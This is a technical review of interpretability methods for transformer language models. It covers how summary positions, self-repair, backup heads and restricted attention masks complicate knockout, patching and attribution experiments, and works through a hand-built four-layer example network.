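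Before the experiments, Khan and colleagues wrote down 12 predictions based on the input's layout and general knowledge of such encoders. Nine were wrong, including that the markers would take in information from names in the first eight layers, that ten heads would account for at least half of the summed effect, and that much of the name's influence would pass through the link between names and descriptions. One of the three correct predictions was that the marker's vector would become sufficient between layers 10 and 16. The failures are a good reason to test every layer instead of only those where a summary seems likely.

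The results cover one bidirectional architecture. In a model with a causal mask, a marker in front of an option could not receive any information from it. A language model generated all 951 questions, which use only four sets of options, and the inputs average about 100 tokens. In one set, the descriptions repeat the names, which makes redundancy especially likely. The model might use different routes for longer texts with more informative descriptions.

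### Full stops and question marks

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues looked for summaries at punctuation by testing both necessity and sufficiency. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on short logic problems. A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the possible answers are "True", "False" and "Unknown". After training, the models answered 93 to 96% of the problems correctly.

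The experimenters then set the residual stream to zero at chosen tokens after a given layer and let the model continue. They zeroed the full stops and the question mark to test whether those tokens were necessary, and zeroed all the other tokens to test whether they were sufficient.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in only the first layer of DeepSeek, and in no layer of Gemma. In Gemma's layers 12, 15 and 17, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary. This pattern is expected if the information is redundant, with punctuation holding enough to produce the answer while other tokens also hold it.

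However, the design is too weak to establish this. The question mark is the last token in the example prompts, and a language model normally makes its prediction at the last token. Zeroing the question mark in a late layer then removes the vector from which the model computes the answer, so the token would be necessary whether or not punctuation stores summaries. It would also become sufficient once attention had moved the relevant information into it from the other tokens. In GPT-2, the question mark alone was sufficient from layer 7 onward, which may show only when that transfer was complete.

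Zero is also an unusual value for a residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it has no special meaning there, and Mueller notes that researchers generally don't consider zeroing a principled method. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zeroing neurons gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other inputs. A zeroed token also still receives some attention. Apart from bias terms, its key and raw attention score are zero, and the softmax gives a score of zero some weight.

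Some of the results in GPT-2 are hard to explain as the removal of content. In layer 4, keeping only the question mark's vector was enough for high accuracy. But accuracy was low when every token except the full stops kept its vector, even though this included the question mark. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. In support, they found that accuracy fell as they left more of the other tokens intact. The full stops were therefore necessary only when the other words were present, so the damage from zeroing them doesn't show that they held unique information.

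The result for DeepSeek's last layer is also puzzling, because Chauhan and colleagues found punctuation sufficient but not necessary there. After the last layer, only the output position affects the prediction, so punctuation should be both if it includes that position and neither otherwise. Perhaps the damaged model always gave the same answer, which was right often enough to produce this result. Comparing its accuracy with that of a constant answer would test this.

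The published version, *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026), explains that it includes the sufficiency test because self-repair can hide the effect of zeroing a token. The test helps with that problem, but like other keep-only designs, it shows what the model can do rather than what it normally does.

A separate experiment gives better evidence of a summary, because it uses real activations instead of zeros. Chauhan and colleagues took the vector at the first full stop of a prompt beginning "Ben is purple." and inserted it into a prompt that didn't mention Ben. They asked "Is Ben purple?" and counted how often the model answered as if it had read the fact. In DeepSeek, the insertion worked just over 20% of the time in the first layers, about 60% in layer 4, and about 20% afterwards. GPT-2's success rate also peaked in layer 4.

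At about the same layer in both models, inserting the sentence's own vectors became much less effective. This fits a short-lived summary, where attention moves information from the sentence to the full stop and soon afterwards to later tokens. The success rate should then fall once other positions hold the content, although the researchers had expected it to stay high if the full stop held a summary.

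The new full stop had little effect on Gemma in any layer. Inserting the first sentence worked in the early layers but largely stopped working in later ones, so the content must have moved elsewhere. It may have gone to a different token, or to several tokens that can each supply it. Inserting the vectors at all the later tokens together, then leaving them out one at a time, would help distinguish these possibilities.

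## Self-repair

Suppose the last "was" normally gets the sentiment only from the comma. An experimenter blocks attention from "was" to the comma, but the model still answers "bad" because a later head that had contributed almost nothing now attends directly to "dull". This is self-repair rather than a redundant route because the later head takes over only after the block.

Single and joint blocks can give the same results for a redundant route as for self-repair. To tell them apart, the experimenter can block attention to the comma while holding the suspected backup at its output from the undisturbed run. A redundant route still delivers the answer, but self-repair fails because the backup can't change its output in response to the block.

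### How much of the damage comes back

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the self-repair that follows the removal of a head as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If nothing else responds, the two are equal and the self-repair is zero. Take a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token. Replacing its output with one from an unrelated text (resample ablation) removes nearly all of that, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. When a helpful head gives a negative value, later components have done worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

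McGrath and colleagues gave their 32-layer Chinchilla model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, this ablation had a smaller effect than logit attribution indicated. One might have expected an effect at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disturb later layers that depend on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

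Over 1,209 prompts, the later layers together restored about 70% of the loss when the removed layer was in the middle of the model. Attention layers accounted for most of the restoration after early removals, and MLPs for most of it after later ones. At layer 23, the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The relation was weak in the first layers because they have almost no direct effect to restore.

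An earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop backups. Dropout can't fully explain self-repair, because Google DeepMind trained this model without it.

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and the prompts covered only one kind of task. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens of the Pythia models' training data. They found self-repair in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models of several sizes. The repair was usually partial, so removing an important head still left a visible loss.

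Self-repair was also very noisy. When the same head was removed, the model might compensate for almost none of the loss on one token and overcompensate on another, so that its prediction improved. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that showed no clear relation to the damage from removing it. An average repair rate therefore can't be used to correct the result of a knockout on a particular prompt.

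### What the final normalisation does

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer follows them in that model. Only the final normalisation can respond to their ablation.

Let $x$ be the final stream at the output position, $\sigma$ its scale and $d$ the direction that gives the logit difference, so that $\text{LD} = d^{\top}x/\sigma$. Removing the head changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the scale to $\sigma'$. The new logit difference is

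$$\text{LD}' = \frac{d^{\top}(x + \Delta h)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\text{LD} + \Delta\text{DE}\right), \qquad \Delta\text{DE} = \frac{d^{\top}\Delta h}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting LD and ΔDE leaves

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\left(\text{LD} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

Rushing and Nanda derive this for a single logit, and the same steps work for the difference between two logits. If the intact score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the scale shrinks by a factor of 1.02, the repair is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19. A 2% change in the scale restores more than a third of the loss.

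The scale usually shrinks because components tend to write in similar directions. Subtracting a vector that points the same way as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, and its random replacement seldom points that way. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% when it was replaced with its average, and 100% when it was replaced with zeros. Zeroing one last-layer head raised the correct token's logit on some tokens where the head had been helping.

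The formula also shows that normalisation adds to the damage when the remaining logit difference is negative, because it multiplies that difference. This is why removing head A in the earlier two-coordinate example took the logit difference to −0.45 rather than −0.25. Bias terms aside, the final normalisation can distort a knockout's measured effect on the logit difference but not on which of the two answers scores higher, because it multiplies both scores by the same positive number.

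Normalisation explains an uncertain share of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda give a figure of around 30%, which they sometimes describe as a share of the self-repair, but they measured it as a share of the head's direct effect. The figure is an average over the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest, with each value capped between 0 and 100%. They point out that the same average could arise if normalisation restored more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases and little in the rest. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

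### Components that stop pushing back

Some self-repair comes from components that had been lowering the correct answer's logit. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to that logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving 0.3. If the experimenter removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting. The logit then falls by only 0.3 instead of 1.0, so the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

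They traced much of it to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but those changes largely cancelled out.

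Heads can do the same thing. In the task with "Mary" and "John", some late heads lower the score of the name that earlier heads have copied. When the copying weakens, so does this suppression. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used this task to divide self-repair into three parts: the release of suppression, the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest copying heads caused 0.97 logits of repair. The release of suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

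They then compared six Pythia models after removing enough copying heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest and largest models gave these results:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by weaker suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Restored in total | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Fall in the logit difference | none (it rose by 0.05) | about 0.38 |

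In the small model, removing the heads did no harm. One reason is that suppression took away 1.1 logits in the intact small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so lifting it could restore less in the large model. The other heads also responded less in the larger models. A knockout could therefore miss an important head in a small model but detect its counterpart in a larger one.

Model size can't be the only factor in how much a model repairs itself. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, but they removed whole layers and tested factual recall. The share of repair measured on one task and one kind of component doesn't carry over to another.

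Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components do the same thing in the intact model, and that the intervention only changes their input. On this account, self-repair is not a special response to damage.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by a dose λ, from 1 (undisturbed) through 0 (midway between the values for the true and the false version of a statement) to −1 (the value for the opposite version). They then measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

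$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a fixed negative slope $\gamma_r$ increases its support for the right answer in proportion to the signal lost, whereas the support from one that switches on only after damage would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses explained 65 to 91% of the variance at two doses in between, depending on the model.

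The proportion of negative slopes is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They also note that another smooth curve might fit just as well as a line. But results from GPT-2 small give the account some support. Seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary" and "John" task followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

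Self-repair still differs from redundancy, because the extra support for the answer appears only once the signal weakens, even though the slope is there beforehand. But because the slope is already there, a mild intervention can also trigger repair, so making the disturbance smaller won't necessarily avoid the problem.

### Finding backup heads

The best-known backup heads are in the "Mary" and "John" circuit in GPT-2 small. The group that first traced the circuit identified eight heads that take over when the three name-copying heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 in the intact model, although their direct contribution had been 2.52.

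| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | After removing the three |
|---|---|---|
| The three copying heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| The eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The known backups gained 1.11 and the heads outside the list gained 1.16, about half of the total. When Gong and colleagues turned the copying heads down in four equal steps, the size of the backups' outputs rose by 3.6 to 3.9% of its original value at each step, which fits a proportional response better than an all-or-nothing one.

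To find such heads without a list, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$ of primary heads. Let $z$ be the vector of all logits, with a subscript for what is missing. The score of a head $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_{S} - z_{S,u}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_{\text{intact}} - z_{u}\right)$$

where the size of a change $v$ in the logits is

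$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ under those probabilities. The measure ignores any shift that affects all tokens equally and gives the most weight to tokens with high $p_i$. A head that has the same effect in both states scores zero, while one that has an effect only once $S$ is gone scores high.

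Gong and colleagues prove that the second removal can be indispensable. Suppose the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{rest}} + \left[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\right] w$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary heads work and 0 without them, $a_b$ is the activity of a backup $b$ (normally 1), and $w$ is the push towards the right answer. An irrelevant head $n$ is just as active but doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model $q$ is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ does. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$. The same is true of $n$. No score based on a head's activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact model can tell the two apart. With the primary heads gone, the bracket becomes $a_b$, and removing $b$ now takes away the whole of $w$.

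This formula describes an OR gate. The output of $b$ never changes, so $b$ is strictly a redundant route, and holding it at its intact output would have no effect. The score therefore finds both kinds of backup. To show that the backup heads in GPT-2 do respond, Gong and colleagues removed the copying heads and held the eight known backups at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, less than the 1.11 the backups had gained, perhaps because other components compensated for them in turn.

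The next table shows how well several scores separate the known backups from the other heads. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Copying heads removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Difference between the two states | 0.941 |
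| The same gradient-based score | Difference between the two states | 0.938 |
| Attention from the output position to "Mary" | Intact | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing states, since the gradient-based score improves almost as much when used this way. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average AUC of only about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage the removal does. Holding the normalisation scales fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling is not the source of the signal.

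The last row shows a limit of the proof, which covers only a head's activity, gradient and removal effect. A measure of what the head attends to, which doesn't involve removing anything, did slightly better than conditional co-ablation. That measure requires knowing that the backups should attend to "Mary", but an experimenter testing for a suspected summary often knows which tokens a backup would have to read.

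Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found complete the circuit. They kept only a chosen set of heads active, removed the copying heads from it, and compared the resulting loss with the loss in the full model. The gap, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. It fell to 0.24 when they added the eight highest-scoring heads, and was 0.50 when they added eight random ones instead.

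Only four of those eight heads were on the original list. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a circuit contains the right heads. Evidence from other mechanisms is also weaker, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 between the score and the repair carried by each head.

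### Recovery from corrupted text

A model can also give the right answer when the damage is in its input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in small attention-only transformers that continue number sequences, and in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged the sequences by replacing numbers, and damaged questions by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or by adding irrelevant sentences.

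They then patched vectors from the clean run into the corrupted run. In the first layer of a ten-layer sequence model, patching a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from patching the output position. The effect shifted between positions in the same order in the language models, at depths that varied with the task.

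Both ends of this pattern would appear in any transformer, as would both ends of a single token's recovery curve. The shift between them shows where the effects of the corrupted tokens go, but not that anything repaired them.

Replacing the attention of all eight heads in one layer with uniform attention also did little harm. With 30% of the numbers in the input set to zero, this lowered accuracy from 67% to 65%, averaged over layers. Garg and Beck conclude that recovery doesn't depend on the heads of any single layer. Recovery may not require a special response, because 2, 4, 6, 0, 10, 12 still contains enough information to predict 14. The explanation would then be redundancy in the text. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as a separate problem from self-repair after an internal ablation.

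The study implies that a damaged prompt makes a poor counterfactual for patching if the model can still recover the answer from it, because the supposedly uninformative run then contains the answer. In a review, replacing "dull" with "great" avoids this problem better than misspelling "dull".

### Knockouts at a summary position

These studies removed heads or layers, changed single neurons or damaged the input, and nearly all of them measured repair at the output position. None blocked edges into a summary token, so the amount of repair after a knockout at the comma is unknown and has to be measured in each experiment.

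Rushing and Nanda's formula can't measure self-repair for a head that writes into the comma, because such a head has a direct effect of zero. The formula would count any damage from removing the head as breakage, even if later layers had prevented most of the damage. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their work covers only the repair of direct effects.

A comparison of two knockouts comes closer. In both, the experimenter blocks the comma from reading "The plot was dull". In the free run, everything later recomputes. In the held run, later heads receive the changed values from the comma, and this change can travel on through the values of further heads to the output, but all attention weights, MLP outputs and normalisation scales keep their original values. Then

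$$\text{repair} = \Delta\text{LD}_{\text{free}} - \Delta\text{LD}_{\text{held}}$$

If the logit difference falls by 1.5 in the held run and by 0.5 in the free run, the repair is about 1.0. This is an estimate because the held run leaves out what the MLPs normally do with the comma's content.

Steering affects the same comparison in the opposite direction. If the comma normally helps "was" attend to "dull", freezing the attention weights protects the answer, so the held run does better than the free one. Repair and steering can therefore cancel, and a difference of zero doesn't rule out either. Releasing the frozen parts separately (first the normalisation, then the MLPs, then the attention weights of each later layer) can show whether a small total difference is the sum of two large, opposing responses.

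One form of repair, which Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair, happens inside the blocked head. If the review contains "dull and dreary", masking "dull" before the softmax shifts some of the head's weight to "dreary", which can supply much the same evidence. Blocking all the tokens that express the verdict at once prevents the head from substituting one for another.

Repair can also change which layer appears to write the summary. Suppose heads in layer 6 normally write the verdict to the comma, but heads in layer 11 can still write it there if it is missing. Blocking layers 5 to 7 then has little effect, while blocking layers 5 to 11 has a large effect, which could wrongly suggest that the summary normally forms in layer 11. Comparing the outputs of the layer-11 heads at the comma in the intact and blocked runs helps avoid this mistake. If those heads already write the verdict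 in the intact run, the two write layers are redundant. If they write it only after the block, layer 6 is the normal write layer and layer 11 is its backup.

An informal observation by Rushing and Nanda hints that heads that write summaries may have fewer backups than the heads that produce the answer. They mention that the model doesn't seem to compensate for losing previous-token heads, which copy information from each token into the next. Of the heads in these studies, previous-token heads are the most similar to those that would write a summary into a comma.

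## Testing the methods where the routes are known

For most of the language models discussed so far, researchers inferred the routes using the same kinds of experiment that need testing. A network built by hand avoids this circularity because its routes are known in advance. The one below is only an illustration, but it contains redundant writes, a direct route and a backup, and it is small enough to check with pencil and paper.

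### A network with four layers

The source holds a verdict $x$, which is 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the counterfactual prompt.

- Layers 1 and 2 each write $x$ to the summary position. The summary's content $p$ is the sum of the two writes, clipped to lie between −1 and 1.
- In layer 3, the output position reads $r = 2p$ from the summary and $d = x$ directly from the source.
- In layer 4, a backup head at the output position reads $b = 1.5\,p\,(1 - |r|/2)$ from the summary.

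The score $y = r + d + b$ stands in for the logit difference. On the original prompt, $p = 1$, $r = 2$ and $d = 1$. The backup adds nothing because $|r|/2 = 1$, so the score is 3. On the counterfactual prompt, the score is −3.

The summary therefore supplies two thirds of the score. Either write alone is enough to fill it. Layer 3 normally reads it, and layer 4 contributes only when less than usual arrives in layer 3. In the table, blocking an edge sets the value it carries to zero, and patching replaces that value with its counterfactual.

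| Intervention | $p$ | $r$ | $d$ | $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Block one write | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Block both writes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block the summary read in layer 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Block the summary reads in layers 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Block the direct read | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Patch one write | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
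| Patch both writes | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Patch $r$ | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Single-layer knockouts are misleading in this network. Neither write seems to matter, and blocking the layer-3 summary read causes a loss of only 0.5, while blocking the direct read causes a loss of 1. The direct route therefore looks twice as important as the summary, although it supplies half as much. Blocking both writes, or both summary reads, gives the correct loss of 2.

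Saliency flow, computed here on the score instead of the loss, produces the same errors. Slightly weakening either write leaves $p$ at 1, because the sum of the two writes is well above the limit, so each write has a saliency of 0. Weakening the layer-3 summary read by 1% lowers $r$ by 0.02 but raises $b$ by 0.015, which gives that edge a saliency of 0.5. The direct read has a saliency of 1. For the summary read, saliency flow and knockout give the same value, a quarter of what the edge contributes in the intact network, so agreement between the two methods is not independent confirmation.

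Logit attribution correctly measures the contributions as 2 for $r$, 1 for $d$ and 0 for $b$. It assigns nothing to the writes and gives no sign of the backup in layer 4.

Patching one write does reveal it, because the values 1 and −1 cancel and leave the summary empty. But patching one write lowers the score by 2 and patching both lowers it by 4, so the writes look additive, as if each supplied half of the summary, and only the knockouts show that one is enough.

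Patching $r$ reverses its sign, which lowers the score by 4, twice the contribution of $r$. The backup stays at zero because it depends only on the size of $r$, and the patch leaves $|r|$ at 2. With other backups, patching can still trigger self-repair, as Rushing and Nanda's experiments with resample ablation showed.

### Adding steering and renormalisation

With a small change, the summary controls how strongly the output position reads the source, instead of storing the information itself. The output position now reads the source directly in layer 3, so that $r = 2|p|x$. Blocking both writes still lowers the score from 3 to 1, but patching both writes now has no effect, because $p = -1$ gives the same strength as $p = 1$. The score also stays at 3 if the experimenter blocks the writes but holds the strength at its original value. In the name-copying experiments by He and colleagues, the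 context tokens had a similar role in two of the templates.

Renormalisation would change the result in the original network if one head performed both reads in layer 3. In this example, the head puts two thirds of its attention on the summary and one third on the source, and multiplies the result by 3. Zeroing the summary's weight gives 2.5, as before. Masking the summary before the softmax moves all the attention to the source, so $d$ rises to 3. The backup adds 1.5, bringing the score to 4.5, which is higher than in the intact network. Even if the experimenter holds the backup at zero, the score is 3, as though the summary had contributed nothing.

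The next table gives the likely effect of each confound on the four methods.

| Confound | Attention knockout | Saliency flow | Path patching | Logit attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant writes | No effect until all are blocked | Near zero if the summary is saturated | Can find each write, but they may look additive | Never shows writes |
| Direct route | Limits the damage from any block on the summary | Scores each route separately | Tests each route separately | Scores each route separately |
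| Self-repair | Understates the normal read | Understates it too | Depends on whether the replacement triggers the backup | Gives the normal contribution but no sign of the backup |
| Steering | Looks like storage | Looks like storage | No effect if both prompts steer alike | Credits the source |
| Renormalisation | Masking strengthens the other edges | Estimates zeroing, not masking | Can occur if the patch changes keys or the length of the stream | Holds the final scale fixed |

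### An order of tests

Every row of the table has some problem, so the methods have to be checked against one another. The order below starts with tests that leave most of the model intact, and its numbers come from the original four-layer network.

1. Check the apparatus. Khan and colleagues compared their instrumented model with the ordinary one on 48 questions and found that no score differed by more than 0.00006. Patching a layer with its own activations changed nothing.
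2. Patch the whole vector at the suspected summary after each layer. In the example, the score is 1 after layer 1, −1 after layer 2 and 3 again after layer 3. The summary is therefore complete after layer 2, and layer 3 reads it.
3. Compute the logit attribution of the undisturbed run, split by position. It gives 2 for the summary and 1 for the source. If the output position reads the summary directly, this is the loss to expect from a complete block.
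4. Block every later position from reading the summary in all later layers, then in smaller groups of layers. The complete block costs 2, as expected, but blocking layer 3 alone costs 0.5. Something in layer 4 makes up the difference.
5. Repeat the smaller block while holding the later components at their normal outputs. The loss rises to 2, so layer 4 is a backup that responds to the block, not a redundant read.
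6. Block all the suspected writes together, then one at a time. The losses are 2 and 0, so the writes are redundant.
7. Repeat the important blocks and patches with attention frozen, and repeat the blocks with zeroing as well as masking. These runs test for steering and renormalisation.

The third step has to come before the knockouts because, without the expected loss of 2 for comparison, a loss of 0.5 would look like a weak summary.

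Saliency flow can be used in screening to suggest edges to test, but not to rule any out, because both writes in the example score zero.

### Models whose masks limit the routes

A four-layer network can't show how well these tests work in a model with thousands of components. Some trained language models provide an intermediate case because their designers restricted which tokens can attend to which, usually to shrink the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. This attention mask determines which routes exist, but not which ones the model uses.

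*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) uses the strictest of these masks. It adds special "gist" tokens after the prompt and prevents all later tokens from attending to the prompt, so anything they use from the prompt must pass through the gist tokens. If an experimenter blocks attention from later tokens to the gist tokens in every layer and the answer still depends on the prompt, the experiment has a bug.

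Blocking one gist token at a time may still have little effect. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) found that different gist tokens have highly correlated attention patterns, so they often collect information from the same parts of the text.

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary punctuation instead. (This is not the group that sorted connections into OR, AND and ADDER gates.) Each token can attend only to the first few tokens of the text, its nearest $n$ neighbours and all earlier separators, which include commas, full stops and line breaks. The mask applies in every head and, in the basic design, in every layer. Once a clause is more than $n$ tokens back, later tokens can attend to its closing comma but not to its words.

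The same rule applies to separators. A comma can collect information from a clause within its own window of $n$ tokens, and it can also attend to earlier commas.

The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the OneRec Team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a model that inserts a dedicated summary token after every chunk of eight text tokens. In a summary-attention layer, each summary token attends only to its own chunk and itself. A text token attends to the text, but not the summary tokens, of its own chunk and the 128 chunks before it, about 1,024 tokens. For all older chunks, it attends only to the summary tokens.

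Unlike the pure version described above, the hybrid version follows every three such layers with one layer of full attention, in which text tokens attend to all earlier text. This reopens the direct route in a quarter of the layers.

### How nearby tokens relay content

Information can travel beyond a limited attention window because a token can collect content from a neighbour in one layer and pass it to a token further along in the next. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains that a window of $w$ tokens lets information travel up to $lw$ tokens in $l$ layers. With SepLLM's window of 256 tokens and the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, that is 8,192 tokens. A clause can therefore influence a distant answer without its content passing through a separator. SepLLM also keeps the first few tokens of the text visible, but they can't carry information from later clauses because the causal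 mask prevents them from attending to those clauses.

Relays also make it less clear what each summary in Kwai Summary Attention contains. The OneRec Team writes that the design compresses each text token exactly once, which is true of the attention edges. But after the first layer, the tokens that follow a chunk may already contain some of its content, which their own summary tokens can then collect. A fact may end up in several summaries, most of them belonging to chunks other than the one that stated it.

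In the pure version of the 36-layer model, a text token can attend at most 1,031 tokens back, so information passed only between text tokens can travel at most about 37,000 tokens over all the layers. Every route from a fact further back must include at least one summary token.

*Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) describes a model in which ordinary tokens attend only to their own sentence and to earlier gist tokens, which stand at the ends of sentences. This design closes the neighbour route, but information can still move from one gist token to the next, because each attends to those before it. An experimenter who blocks attention to one sentence's gist token should therefore block it from later gist tokens as well as from ordinary ones.

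### What a knockout should find

One complete knockout exists for SepLLM, though Chen and colleagues ran it to compare methods for saving memory. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without retraining it, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt. They compared SepLLM with StreamingLLM, which keeps the first tokens and the nearest ones but not the distant separators.

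| Tokens kept | Correct answers | Share of the KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.3% | 100% |
| First tokens, separators and 256 neighbours | 77.2% | 47.4% |
| First tokens and 256 neighbours | 68.6% | 26.0% |
| First tokens and 380 neighbours | 71.4% | 47.5% |

Removing the distant separators lowered the score by 8.6 points. Using about the same amount of memory for extra neighbours still left it 5.8 points lower. In another control, keeping one token at fixed intervals worked much worse than keeping the separators. The separators evidently supplied something that neighbours and arbitrary tokens did not.

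Chen and colleagues conclude that separators contain the information in their segments. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because with 256 neighbours the model can probably still attend to the whole current problem. The distant separators would then belong mainly to the worked examples and might only signal the format of an answer. The researchers' other test is harder to explain that way. They hid a fact in a long text and removed the fact's words from the cache. The model could still retrieve the fact in most cases, whereas StreamingLLM failed.

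Neither result locates the summary, because the mask acts in every layer at once. To find the read layers, an experimenter could start with SepLLM's mask and block distant separators in one window of layers at a time. To find the write layers, the same window could stop separators from attending to their own segments. Both searches should use answers that need distant text. *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) offers a way to choose them, by comparing how well a model predicts each token with the full context and with the local segment alone. (The paper uses this comparison to weight the training loss.)

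The pure 4-billion-parameter version of Kwai Summary Attention found 97.5% of single hidden facts in texts of 128,000 tokens. If a fact is more than 37,000 tokens back, blocking attention to all summary tokens in all layers must reduce the model to guessing, because the attention mask leaves no other route to the fact. This experiment would therefore test whether the knockout works correctly.

The informative experiment blocks only the summaries of the chunks that state the fact. If the model still retrieves the fact, other summaries hold a copy. The experimenter can then stop text tokens in later chunks from attending to the fact's own words, so that the fact can reach those tokens only through the summaries of the chunks that state it. With that restriction in place, blocking attention from those summary tokens to their chunks, one group of layers at a time, should show which layers write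 the fact into the summaries. The mask doesn't determine these layers, because it lets summary tokens attend to their chunks in every layer.

In the hybrid version, the same blocks might have no effect, because the full-attention layers provide a direct route. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next version of the design, describes an experiment that closed most of that route. The OneRec Team froze a hybrid model and limited its full-attention layers to nearby text and the first few tokens, leaving the summary-attention layers unchanged. The model then retrieved information poorly on RULER, a benchmark for long texts, even though the nearby and initial tokens had received much of the attention. When the full-attention layers could also attend to the 4,096 distant tokens with the largest attention weights, chosen in groups of four, the model scored 65.0%,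 compared with 65.4% with full access.

The summaries alone were therefore not enough for the hybrid model, even though the pure version can retrieve facts without any direct route. A model may not have learned to rely on a route that is available to it. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) may explain why. It reports that local patterns tend to adapt faster during training and can keep a model from learning to use compressed tokens. Its design gives local text a separate branch to prevent this.

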